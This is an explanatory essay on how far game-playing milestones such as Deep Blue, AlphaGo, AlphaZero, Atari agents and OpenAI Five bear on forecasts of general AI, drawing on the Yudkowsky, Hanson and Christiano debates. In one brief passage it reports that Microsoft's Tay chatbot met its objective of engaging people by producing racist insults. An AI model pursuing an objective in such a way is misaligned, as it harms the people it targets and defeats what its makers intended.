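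McCarthy's diagnosis has held up better than his forecast about Go. He wrote that dividing the board into parts was absolutely necessary for Go, which repeats the old chess assumption that programs must do whatever people need to do. AlphaGo's programmers didn't build in this step. Its network may have learned to judge regions separately, but its search chooses among moves on the whole board. AlphaGo did, however, return to concentrating on a few promising moves, as McCarthy had said any Go program would have to.

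### How far a result should move a forecast

The chess story suggests a general rule. A result is evidence that general AI is near to the extent that the result is more likely if general AI is near than if it is far off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, can be used to calculate how much the result should change the probability that general AI is near.

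A forecaster in 1989 might give general AI a 20% chance of being near, meaning that it arrives within 30 years. (All probabilities in this example are invented.) Out of 1,000 imaginary futures, general AI is then near in 200 and far off in 800. She expects a computer to beat the world chess champion by 2000 either way, because chess programs keep improving with the hardware. She puts the chance at 95% if general AI is near and 90% if it is far off, so the win happens in 190 of the near futures and 720 of the far ones. General AI is near in 190 of those 910 futures, or 21%, so the win raises her forecast by about one percentage point.

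Someone could really have held such an expectation. McCarthy said in his 1989 talk that a program might beat the world champion in 1992.

She would have learned more if the win had not come. There is no win in 10 of the near futures and 80 of the far ones, so her forecast would have dropped from 20% to 11% (10 out of 90).

Now suppose she hears that a single program has read the rules of fifty games it had never seen and, within a week, played all of them at expert level. She would expect this only if general methods were working, so she gives it a 40% chance if general AI is near and 4% if it is far off. It happens in 80 of the 200 near futures and 32 of the 800 far ones, so the probability that general AI is near becomes 80 out of 112, or 71%.

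The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if near ÷ probability if far off).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Her starting odds are 1 to 4. The chess win has a ratio of about 1.06, so it barely changes them. The fifty games have a ratio of 10, so they raise the odds to 10 to 4.

A result can be very surprising and still have a ratio of 1. If she had given the chess win a 5% chance in both cases, it would have astonished her but left her forecast at 20%. Something similar happened to McDermott, who told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He was wrong about chess programs, but he saw no reason to expect a breakthrough in AI generally.

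In practice, the hard part is estimating how likely the result would be if general AI were far off. Anyone who agreed with Hofstadter in 1979 would have put this probability close to zero for a champion chess program, and would have taken news of one as overwhelming evidence that general AI was not far off. Deep Blue's design showed that the estimate was badly wrong. In 2016, critics charged that people impressed by AlphaGo were repeating the chess mistake. Whether the critics were right also depends on how likely AlphaGo's win was without any progress toward general intelligence.

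### What a match against a human measures

A short match is a noisy test even of chess ability. Kasparov resigned the second game in 1997 in a position that players on the internet soon showed to be a draw. If he had drawn it and the other results had been the same, the match would have ended 3–3. If he had also avoided his blunder in the sixth game and drawn that, he would have won the match. Deep Blue missed chances as well, including a draw in the first game. Kasparov and Deep Blue drew half their games. Two exactly equal players who draw at that rate each have about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, and about 23% of such matches are ties.

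More games would reduce the noise, but the two sides would still differ in ways that have little to do with intelligence. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts these differences into seven kinds.

| Kind of fairness | What would have to be equal | In the chess and Go matches |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | A person entered the board position for AlphaGo |
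| Output | How each side can act | A person placed AlphaGo's stones |
| Experience | Amount of practice | AlphaGo's self-play network played 1.28 million games in a day |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have worked out | Deep Blue had stored openings and endgames |
| Compute | Computing power | Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, tiredness and so on | Kasparov said that losing the second game ruined his concentration in later ones |
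| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | People have far more, but it is little use on a board |

Human competitions usually have rules only about input and output. If one grandmaster has studied more or stays calmer than another, people call that skill, but they may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

Trying to remove the differences leads to absurd results. The organisers could let Kasparov try out moves on a spare board, then give him the stored openings, then a computer, and eventually the same program would be choosing the moves for both sides. Or they could take aids away from the machine, but everything it does is calculation, so there is no obvious place to stop. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a machine practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete completely fairly, and that success at any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence.

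A forecaster doesn't need a fair match, though. An unfair win would still be strong evidence if the machine's advantages could not have produced it without a general method. The table is more useful to her as a list of possible explanations for a win other than a general method. In Deep Blue's case, compute and stored knowledge explain most of the result.

People also read too much into a machine's win because a person with one ability usually has related ones. A Go champion could also play on a board of a different size, or lose on purpose if asked. Canaan and colleagues note that most game-playing programs of the time could not adapt in this way, so a program's win was much weaker evidence of other abilities.

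### Milestones and benchmarks

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, contrast milestones with benchmarks, which are sets of test cases that pose different challenges. They admire the famous wins over human champions but find it hard to learn much from them. The winning systems combine several components, so it is difficult to tell which one mattered. These systems are also too expensive to test in many variations, and usually no other system has solved the same problem.

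To measure planning, for example, Volz and Naujoks would have researchers choose several games that all require planning but share no other required ability. Ideally, the researchers could also adjust how much planning each game needs. They would record how people, simple programs and a player making random moves score on the same games, for comparison. They would also check that trivial changes, such as giving an object a different colour, don't affect the results.

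McCarthy's wide chessboard would make a good test of this kind, because a program that can divide a position into parts should lose little strength on it. He also wanted tournaments to severely limit computation, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines. A programmer could then not win by using a faster computer.

A varied benchmark can be stronger evidence than a milestone because a trick that works for one of its games is unlikely to work for all of them. High scores are therefore less probable if general AI is far off, which makes the likelihood ratio larger. But Volz and Naujoks warn that if researchers get credit only for improving a particular score, they will develop methods that suit the test and little else. High scores then become likely whether or not general AI is near, and the ratio falls back towards 1.

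## The argument that AlphaGo showed general progress

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people occasionally asked him for signs that advanced AI might be close. He considered this win a sign, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or self-driving cars. He was alarmed that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might have succeeded because human intelligence is not very complicated and existing algorithms were already touching "keystone, foundational aspects" of it. He was not claiming that deep learning would lead to general AI on its own.

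His argument has roughly four steps:

1. AlphaGo's methods were not specific to Go.
2. They matched an intuition that people have but cannot put into rules.
3. They produced a gain far ahead of the trend in computer Go.
4. So current algorithms have probably captured something basic about intelligence.

The last step is a proposed explanation of the other three, so it could be wrong even if they are all true. They support it more strongly the less likely they would be if the algorithms had captured nothing basic.

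### How general the methods were

In *Game over?* (Le Roux and Mollard, 2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom said AlphaGo was more interesting than Deep Blue or Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, because its algorithms were potentially more general-purpose. DeepMind had already used a related approach in DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of old Atari video games. According to the London Review of Books (2016), DQN received an array of pixels, with nothing to indicate that it was fighting aliens in *Space Invaders*, and had to discover which patterns mattered. Yudkowsky counted DQN as an earlier sign of general progress because a single design had learned many different games.

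AlphaGo itself was less general than this suggests. Miles Brundage, who studies AI forecasting and policy, published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before the match with Lee Sedol. In it, he pointed out that AlphaGo's search used some features of Go positions that the programmers had chosen by hand. DeepMind had also trained the program in separate stages, following a sequence worked out by researchers who knew Go well. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied DQN unchanged to Go and got the same result.

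*go google go*, a 2016 computer science blog post, noted that AlphaGo had no built-in Go strategy and that its approach could work for most two-player games. But the writer guessed that it would "fail miserably" at chess, and wanted to see someone try. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with the same algorithm that it used for Go and shogi. By then, AlphaGo Zero had also dropped AlphaGo's hand-chosen features. The claim that the methods were general therefore had better support at the end of 2017 than when Yudkowsky first relied on it.

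DeepMind's methods were still general only in a limited sense. Brundage distinguished "general approaches for building narrow systems" from general approaches for building general systems. DeepMind's algorithm could produce a champion at chess or at Go, but a network trained on chess could not play Go. Brundage thought general systems would need transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do better on another, and he had seen no breakthrough in transfer comparable to AlphaGo.

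### Intuition, vision and Go

When he announced the win, Hassabis described Go as a game that people play mainly by intuition and feel. According to the physicist Steve Hsu (2020), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, later recalled in an interview that researchers had generally agreed that a superhuman Go program would truly understand the game and develop intuition for it. This expectation resembles the old assumption that a machine could play chess well only if it had the abilities people use.

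AlphaGo's network resembles intuition in that it is hard to explain. Hsu points out that people can read all of its millions of parameters and still not know how it plays. Professional players often cannot explain their own judgements as rules either.

Yudkowsky went further, arguing that human masters learn Go intuitively because the learning algorithm in the brain's cortex happens to work well on many kinds of problem. If deep learning could do something similar, it might be starting to generalise as the cortex does.

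One commenter in the LessWrong thread supported this by comparing Go with vision. The commenter argued that a strong Go player has to work out sequences of moves quickly during the game and also build up a feel for positions over years of experience. Computers had been good at the first for a while. The second was new, and it came from the same type of network that had recently become good at recognising images. The commenter used this to support a wider argument from the brain's shared circuitry.

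Someone replied that a laptop runs a spreadsheet and a video game on the same circuits. The commenter accepted the comparison and said it supported the argument, because the universality of the brain's circuitry was a key discovery. That is fair, but most of the work is in writing a program for each task, which is still necessary on a universal machine even though nobody has to invent new circuits.

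Another participant thought AlphaGo was no stronger a sign of general progress than the image networks of 2012. The image networks had learned to match pictures to labels, such as dog breeds, and AlphaGo had learned to match board positions to moves and values. Anyone who had already revised a forecast because of the image networks had less reason to revise it again because of AlphaGo.

Commenters also argued about whether AlphaGo learned as efficiently as people do. The commenter who had compared Go with vision estimated that a 30-year-old professional has about 40,000 hours of experience (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 20 years). That might amount to between 100,000 and a million games, or 20 to 200 million positions, if it includes the published games that professionals skim in a few minutes. AlphaGo's 160,000 human games fell within that range, so the amounts looked similar. Others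 thought the estimate for humans was too high, since even 100,000 games over ten years is 27 a day.

The comparison also left out self-play. The value network trained on 30 million games, 30 times the highest estimate for a professional. At an hour a game, playing that many would take a person more than 3,000 years without a break. So AlphaGo may have matched human intuition about Go, but the thread did not show that it learned this intuition as efficiently as people do.

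### Whether the gain was a jump

Yudkowsky took the claim that AlphaGo was a "decade ahead of trend" from DeepMind's announcement. Handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player can start with, are a convenient unit for checking it. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for a difference of roughly one grade, or dan. Before AlphaGo, top professionals could give the best programs a three-stone start and still win, according to University of Alberta course notes on computer Go.

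Brundage thought the jump was smaller than it looked, because other programs had already begun to improve quickly by adding neural networks. A program by one or two researchers at Facebook had gained two or three dan in a few months to reach 5 dan on an internet Go server, and an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan there in January 2016.

AlphaGo also used far more hardware than its rivals. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. On 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than the established programs Crazy Stone and Zen. The additional hardware raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the distance from amateur to professional, with no change to the algorithm. Brundage extended this trend to the longer thinking time of the Seoul match and estimated that extra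 computation alone might bring AlphaGo to about 3,500, close to Lee's level.

But hardware doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's strength. Facebook's program was only about as strong as Zen, even though it could use 64 graphics processors, eight times as many as the AlphaGo version in DeepMind's main comparison with other programs. It did have fewer ordinary processors than that version. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 people was also much larger than that of any earlier Go project Brundage knew of.

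Brundage also doubted that the result had come a decade early. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too soon. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. But Bostrom had written in 2014 that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Progress had slowed after 2011, so people who extended the trend from different years got very different dates.

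#### Christiano's recalculation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to advance fairly smoothly, told Yudkowsky in September 2021 that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published the discussion as a transcript. Christiano said that programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, with about one of those stones coming from extra computation, which was roughly in line with the trend. It needed only another stone or two to reach Lee's level.

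AlphaGo Zero was harder to fit to the trend because it was about another eight stones stronger. Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years ahead, then recalculated using Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which was 16 years of progress at the earlier rate of about 200 points a year. Only five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and something more because self-play ratings exaggerate differences at the top. His final best guess was about ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

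Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked stones in hindsight as a unit that made the jump seem predictable. To him, going from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years seemed an enormous leap. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. On these figures, the "decade ahead" claim is doubtful for the program Yudkowsky was writing about in January 2016 and about right for the one that replaced it 21 months later.

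They disagreed more deeply about what such a jump means. Christiano thought it happened because very few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind did. He argued that big jumps are common when a technology is small and neglected but become rare once a large industry is competing to improve it, and that general AI would come from an industry spending billions. Yudkowsky thought general AI could be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the atomic bomb, where one new insight made something work for the first time.

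*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* agrees that AlphaGo was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. But it contrasts this with the gradual improvement of chess programs, Christiano's preferred example, and warns that people can get any answer they want by choosing the right comparison. Christiano and Yudkowsky record that in November 2021 Yudkowsky offered another game-playing program, EfficientZero, as evidence against Christiano because it had learned Atari games unusually fast. Like AlphaGo, this example leaves open whether such jumps also happen in larger fields.

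Christiano complained that Yudkowsky made no short-term predictions that would separate their views. In January 2016, Yudkowsky had named a similar sudden jump in machines' ability to write programs as one possible sign. Machines have since become strong programmers, but they improved over a long series of models, which fits Christiano's account better than a single jump would.

If Christiano is right about neglect, the large jump in Go is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion, because a rich company could have produced it whether or not its algorithms had captured anything basic about intelligence. Brundage concluded more narrowly that deep learning kept improving as DeepMind gave it more data and hardware, even on a task that people had thought required human judgement. Christiano's objection does not undermine that conclusion.

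### Whether the argument proves too much

A commenter in the LessWrong thread replied that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much", because the same reasoning would have led people to false conclusions in the past. The announcement by Silver and Hassabis lists earlier games that computers had mastered, beginning with noughts and crosses in 1952 and including checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997. After checkers or chess, someone could have argued that intelligence is founded on searching through many combinations, and that general AI now needed only better rules of thumb. They could have answered the objection that programs were still bad at Go by pointing out that people play Go and chess with the same kind of brain.

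The commenter gave a second example, from Go. Programs using Monte Carlo tree search became strong amateurs, but adding more search was not enough to reach professional level, and DeepMind had to add networks that learned. When the programs became strong amateurs, someone could have argued that professionals don't have a different kind of cortex from strong amateurs, which was true but did not mean that the programs' method could reach professional level.

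Yudkowsky had denied that Deep Blue's success at chess was a sign of general progress, and another commenter noted that AlphaGo's methods, not its win, had impressed Yudkowsky. Deep Blue's hand-written value function would have been useless in another game, whereas AlphaGo had learned its own. Someone who cares about this difference can be impressed by AlphaGo but not by Deep Blue.

TD-Gammon, which two people in the thread mentioned, is a harder case for him. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built this backgammon program in the early 1990s. It used a neural network, learned by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. It had much of what later made AlphaGo seem different from Deep Blue, yet for two decades nobody got comparable results in chess or Go with the same method. In early 2016, AlphaGo's method might also have failed to carry over to other games. AlphaZero's success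 in three games the following year made that much less likely, though all three were board games.

AlphaGo still has some value as evidence despite the objection. A commenter asked whether decades of failure at Go, despite great effort, would have been a sign that smarter-than-human AI was far away. If so, success must be at least slight evidence that it is closer.

### AlphaGo Zero and the exchange of October 2017

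Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about the speed of AI progress since 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* describes their long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias* late that year and a live debate in June 2011. They used "foom" to mean one AI system suddenly improving itself until it far surpasses everything else. Yudkowsky thought this likely and expected a few deep insights about a system's basic design to matter most. Hanson expected progress to depend on a large stock of knowledge and many specialised parts, which companies would develop and trade with each other.

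Yudkowsky had already argued in March 2016 that AlphaGo supported his view, because one company with a big insight had overtaken everyone else. DeepMind did not work with the companies that sold Go programs, and it reused little of other programmers' work apart from Monte Carlo tree search.

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger example. He wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, including standard opening sequences and expert teaching, and had played better as a result. Such accumulated knowledge was supposed to slow AI down. The design had also become simpler. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than human players, without any program improving itself.

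He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But people had needed centuries to learn, in that same closed system, what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. If Hanson's side now claimed that the real world holds knowledge no AI could pick up so quickly, he wanted them to write that down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

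Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many tools that beat people at particular jobs. A sorting algorithm can order a million names in about a second, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, predicts better than people can from the same numbers. Both work in many fields, and neither brought general AI close. He praised DeepMind for adding a tool but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or nearly the last.

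Hanson added that experience with software shows that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that managing the complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. According to notes by the research group AI Impacts on a conversation with him, he similarly held that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value is in the more specific ones. He therefore thought one capable system built mainly from one simple tool was not much evidence either way.

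Several people who replied to Hanson thought this was too dismissive. One wrote that earlier game programs used a complicated combination of parts to capture the structure of the game, and that AlphaGo Zero had made much of that combination unnecessary. On this view, AlphaGo Zero was a new tool that replaced several in Hanson's collection. Another participant defended a version of Hanson's position with the example of a toolbox. Its tools are specialised, though not for particular products such as wardrobes or chests of drawers, and someone with enough of them can build almost anything.

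AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can quickly rediscover human knowledge when that knowledge follows from rules it already has. Go openings are an example, because a program can test any of them by playing the game out. Self-play could not teach a program which mushrooms are poisonous, and Hanson's claim was about the whole economy, where much of the knowledge is more like this. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 assessment of their debate, counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky and language models, which learn from a large share of what people have written, as evidence for Hanson.

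### The tests people named in 2017

Under Hanson's reply, someone asked what evidence would convince his supporters that a sudden leap was likely. One participant, who leaned towards Hanson but was unsure, named a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and much the same throughout, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. This participant wrote that AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a trend, but that a single case was weak evidence. Someone else thought AlphaGo Zero was already the third or fourth case, after image recognition and the Atari programs.

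Another participant proposed a test of whether a self-improving AI would take off. If researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own design and saw no large improvement, takeoff would look less likely.

Neuroscientists have not reached the consensus about the brain. The test about complexity has had a clearer result, and it favours Yudkowsky on the design of the network itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could do much more, although its design was almost the same. One type of neural network, the transformer, replaced the different methods researchers had once used for language and for much of image and speech processing. By 2025 several companies had published the designs of models that outperformed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and these models were still built around a transformer.

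The work around the network did become more complex. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* takes this as typical of recent progress. Companies now filter enormous collections of text, train models in several stages and connect the finished models to other software. Whether capability has grown "without complexity" depends on whether this work counts as complexity, which the people who proposed the test did not specify.

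The simple designs also did not bring the small, sudden projects that Yudkowsky had expected. In his debate with Hanson, he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. But the 2023 review points out that the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and that most of the gains depended on that growth.

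## What makes Go easier than the world, and what video games added

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered centuries of Go knowledge in three days partly because Go suits computers well. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would carry over readily to other problems, explaining that "games are a very, very unusual thing." At least seven properties of Go helped AlphaGo, and many everyday tasks lack them.

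| Property of Go | Where AlphaGo relied on it | An everyday task without it |
|---|---|---|
| No chance | Each move leads to exactly one position, so the search tree branches only where a player chooses | Driving to the airport, which takes 30 minutes one day and 70 the next |
| Full view of the board | The search starts from the actual position | Buying a used car from someone who knows its faults |
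| Few distinct actions | The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the search counts visits to each | Reaching for a cup, which an arm can do along countless slightly different paths |
| A perfect simulator | The search tries moves without playing them, and self-play produces millions of exact games | Screwing a cap onto a bottle, where the result depends on grip and friction |
| Short games | The self-play network finished 1.28 million games in a day and learned from each result | Choosing a career, which can take decades to turn out well or badly |
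| A clear verdict | Every finished game told the value network who had won | Bringing up a child |
| Many human games | The first network imitated moves from 160,000 recorded games | Sorting out a dead relative's papers, which few people do often and nobody records |

Chance is probably the easiest obstacle to deal with. TD-Gammon handled the dice in backgammon more than twenty years before AlphaGo. Two dice have 21 distinct rolls, so a search has to evaluate 21 positions after each move instead of one, but it can average over them.

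Hidden information makes a game harder because a search no longer has a single position to start from. In two-player Texas Hold'em poker, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards, and how likely each pair is depends on how that opponent bets. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student, told Quanta that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information and that most AI researchers had neglected it. Even so, in January 2017, a program that Brown had built with his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player Hold'em.

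The number of actions matters because AlphaGo's search considers moves one at a time. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (Stein, 2018) describes a robot looking for someone's office in a building it has never entered. At every instant, the robot could move in an almost unlimited number of ways. A person who hears a fire alarm thinks of the door, the hall and the stairs, and doesn't plan which foot to start with.

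Stein and his colleagues gave a simulated robot steps of this larger size. Each action meant going to one edge of the area it had mapped and exploring beyond it. The robot learned to estimate how likely each edge was to lead to the goal, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's chose among them. It reached the goal much sooner than a robot that treated all unmapped space as empty and kept going into offices. So tree search can work outside games once someone has turned the problem into something like a board. But the researchers designed these actions for navigating buildings, and Stein admits they would be useless for washing dishes.

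In December 2018 Hassabis, the head of the company that built AlphaGo, told VentureBeat that games are manageable for a machine partly because "the transition model between states is very well-specified and easy to learn". A transition model is a model of the environment, which in Go is just the rules. Hassabis conceded that the real world is much harder to model, but said that a machine needs such a model to plan there.

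Small errors in a learned model add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 20 steps in a row right 82% of the time, but 150 steps, the length of a typical Go game, only 22% of the time. Engineers can't always avoid this by writing a better simulator. Chelsea Finn, then working on robot arms, told Quanta that simulations supply basic physics but miss the details of contact between surfaces, so a robot has to practise on real bottle caps.

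Go is also easier because winning is exactly what the programmers want. Elsewhere, a program can meet a clear objective in a way its makers regret. On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay with the objective of engaging people. According to Domingos, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do this. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

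Go is a pure example of a closed task, meaning one with fixed, known rules, a limited set of actions and an automatic verdict on success. In such a task, one property can make up for the loss of another. For example, AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because it could use the rules and the verdict to generate as many games as it needed. To find out which properties AlphaGo's methods depended on, researchers had to remove some and keep the rest, and video games gave them a convenient way to do this.

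### Atari and the problem of finding the first reward

Before AlphaGo existed, DeepMind's Atari program, DQN, had already learned to play games without being given the rules or a neatly laid-out board. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), it received only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. It beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games, and in more than half of the 49 it reached over 75% of a professional human tester's level. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would destroy the wall from behind.

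In a 2016 blog post, *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, Microsoft researcher John Langford focused more on the games where DQN did badly, which he put at about a quarter of the total. He suspected the cause was how DQN explored. It usually took the action it currently rated highest and occasionally took a random one. He thought a program like this could learn only behaviour that is rewarded quickly or that it can reach by a series of small improvements.

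If a lock has two buttons, opens after 20 correct presses in a row and resets after any wrong one, someone pressing at random will need about a million attempts on average (2²⁰). Remembering which button failed at each stage reduces this to at most 21, because each failure reveals the correct button for that stage. Langford pointed to theoretical work that had found exponential gaps of this kind. But the efficient strategies relied on a table of situations, and a video game has far more possible screens than any table could hold.

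This problem doesn't show up in Go because every game has a winner. Even when two copies of a program play each other with random moves, one wins and the other loses, so learning can begin with the first game. The copies also stay evenly matched as they improve, so both keep winning often.

Langford also doubted that AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to other board games, since Monte Carlo tree search was known to work unusually well in Go. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi largely answered that doubt. His point about exploration held up better, and *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates it best. *LESSON* (2023) describes how the player must cross rooms full of ladders, ropes, enemies and traps by jumping, climbing and timing moves precisely. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 4,753 for a human gamer and 0 for random play.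 MuZero also scored 0, despite having a learned model and a tree search. A search cannot steer towards a reward if the program has not learned from experience that the reward exists.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a substitute for the table. They trained one network to predict the output of another, whose connections were random and fixed, for each screen. The predictions become more accurate on screens like those the first network has often seen, so a large error is a sign that the program has reached somewhere new. They gave the program a bonus in proportion to the error. The program was the first to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally finished the first level.

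A program rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of something random that never stops being new, which VentureBeat mentions as the "noisy TV problem". *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a machine that could collect novelty in a busy city by standing still and watching the traffic. The paper's Atari program, also called Agent57, therefore measured short-term novelty by features the player can control. It combined this with a long-term bonus like Burda's and a controller that learned when to explore and how much weight to give distant rewards. In March 2020 it became the first program to score above the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

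Earlier average scores had hidden how little progress there was on the hardest games. Puigdomènech and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs tested on 20 games. One scores 500% of the human level on eight games, 200% on four and nothing on the other eight, for an average of 240%. The other scores 150% on every game, so its average is lower even though it can play all 20. Judged on every game rather than on the average, programs published in 2019 were still failing at the games that those of 2012 had failed at. The *Agent57* post also describes the old method of exploring at random as far too slow on such games, much as Langford had four years earlier.

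Agent57 needed an enormous amount of play. The score tables in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) give its results after 90 billion frames per game, which is more than 47 years at the console's 60 frames a second. The same tables show how quickly the amount of play needed fell. After a billion frames of *Alien*, Agent57 scored about 3,100, less than half the human gamer's 7,128. Its successor scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play.

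### StarCraft II and the hidden map

In *StarCraft II*, players build armies and fight for control of a map, but they see only the areas where they have soldiers or buildings. They often have to make thousands of moves in a game, and make them quickly. In early 2018, Quanta still described it as a game that AI had not beaten. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level the following year.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares AlphaStar's design with that of the paper's own program. AlphaStar's network had a form of memory, so it could take account of things no longer in view. DeepMind trained a league of programs instead of using ordinary self-play, and trained some of them specifically to beat certain others. This helps in a game where strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, because a program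 that plays only its latest copy may go round the circle without getting stronger.

DeepMind also gave AlphaStar two kinds of help during training. It used statistics from recorded human games to guide decisions such as the order in which to construct buildings, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned without human games. It also gave the value function, which helped train the policy, the whole state of the game, including enemy positions the policy couldn't see. The policy still had to act on partial information. Training this way outside a game would require access to the hidden information. A used-car buyer, for example, would need sellers to reveal every fault after each sale.

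### Dota 2 and very long games

*Dota 2* also hides much of the map, and it adds teamwork. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. In a typical 45-minute game, OpenAI Five, which Berner's team at OpenAI built, made about 20,000 decisions, compared with 150 moves in a game of Go. It chose each one from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

When a game involves so many decisions, a win is very weak evidence that any one of them was good. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its search produced an improved choice at every move for the network to copy. The Dwarkesh Podcast contrasts this with a common way of training language models, which requires working out which of more than 100,000 word fragments led to a right answer. In the VentureBeat article, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called such occasional rewards "wimpy" and suggested setting subgoals and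 rewarding those too.

OpenAI Five did not search, and OpenAI used a remedy similar to Hinton's suggestion. Team members who knew the game wrote a reward that also counted things like collecting resources and heroes dying. Berner and colleagues report that these additional signals were important for successful training. The program therefore got feedback every few moments, while AlphaGo got it once per game, and the team had decided in advance what counted as progress towards a win.

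OpenAI simplified the game in other ways too:

- The program could play with only 17 of the 117 heroes.
- The team removed items that let a player control several units at once.
- Hand-written rules decided the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities.
- The program received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game instead of pixels. OpenAI wanted to study strategy, not vision, and drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the cost.

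The teamwork was also easier than it sounds, because copies of the same network controlled all five heroes and had almost the same information. A person who joins four strangers online, by contrast, has to predict what they will do.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. VentureBeat reported in 2018 that it played 180 years' worth of games a day. If that rate held throughout, it played about 32,000 years' worth in total. The game's publisher kept changing the rules during training, and OpenAI's engineers adapted the network more than twenty times rather than start again. One new version came out days before the most important match.

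OpenAI Five won that match against the world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days to see whether anyone could find a weakness. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games by OpenAI's count, which included 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

One experiment bears directly on planning. Training gives less weight to rewards further in the future, and a setting called the horizon controls how fast that weight falls. With a three-minute horizon, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its full value. With a twelve-minute horizon, it counts for about 43%. Berner's team took a version of the program trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, which were between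 six and twelve minutes. The program had evidently learned to act for results several minutes away, although it never simulated what would happen next during a game.

### Minecraft and the learned model

Each game of *Minecraft* starts in a new, randomly generated world made of blocks, and there is no fixed way to win. Researchers turned it into a closed task by setting the goal of finding a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The player has to chop wood to make a wooden pickaxe, use that to mine stone for a better one, and then mine iron to make a pickaxe that can mine diamond.

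*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, a program that learned to do this without human examples. It has three networks. The first learns to predict the result of an action, the second estimates how good the predicted results are, and the third learns to choose actions. The second and third train on sequences that the first predicts from situations Dreamer has actually encountered.

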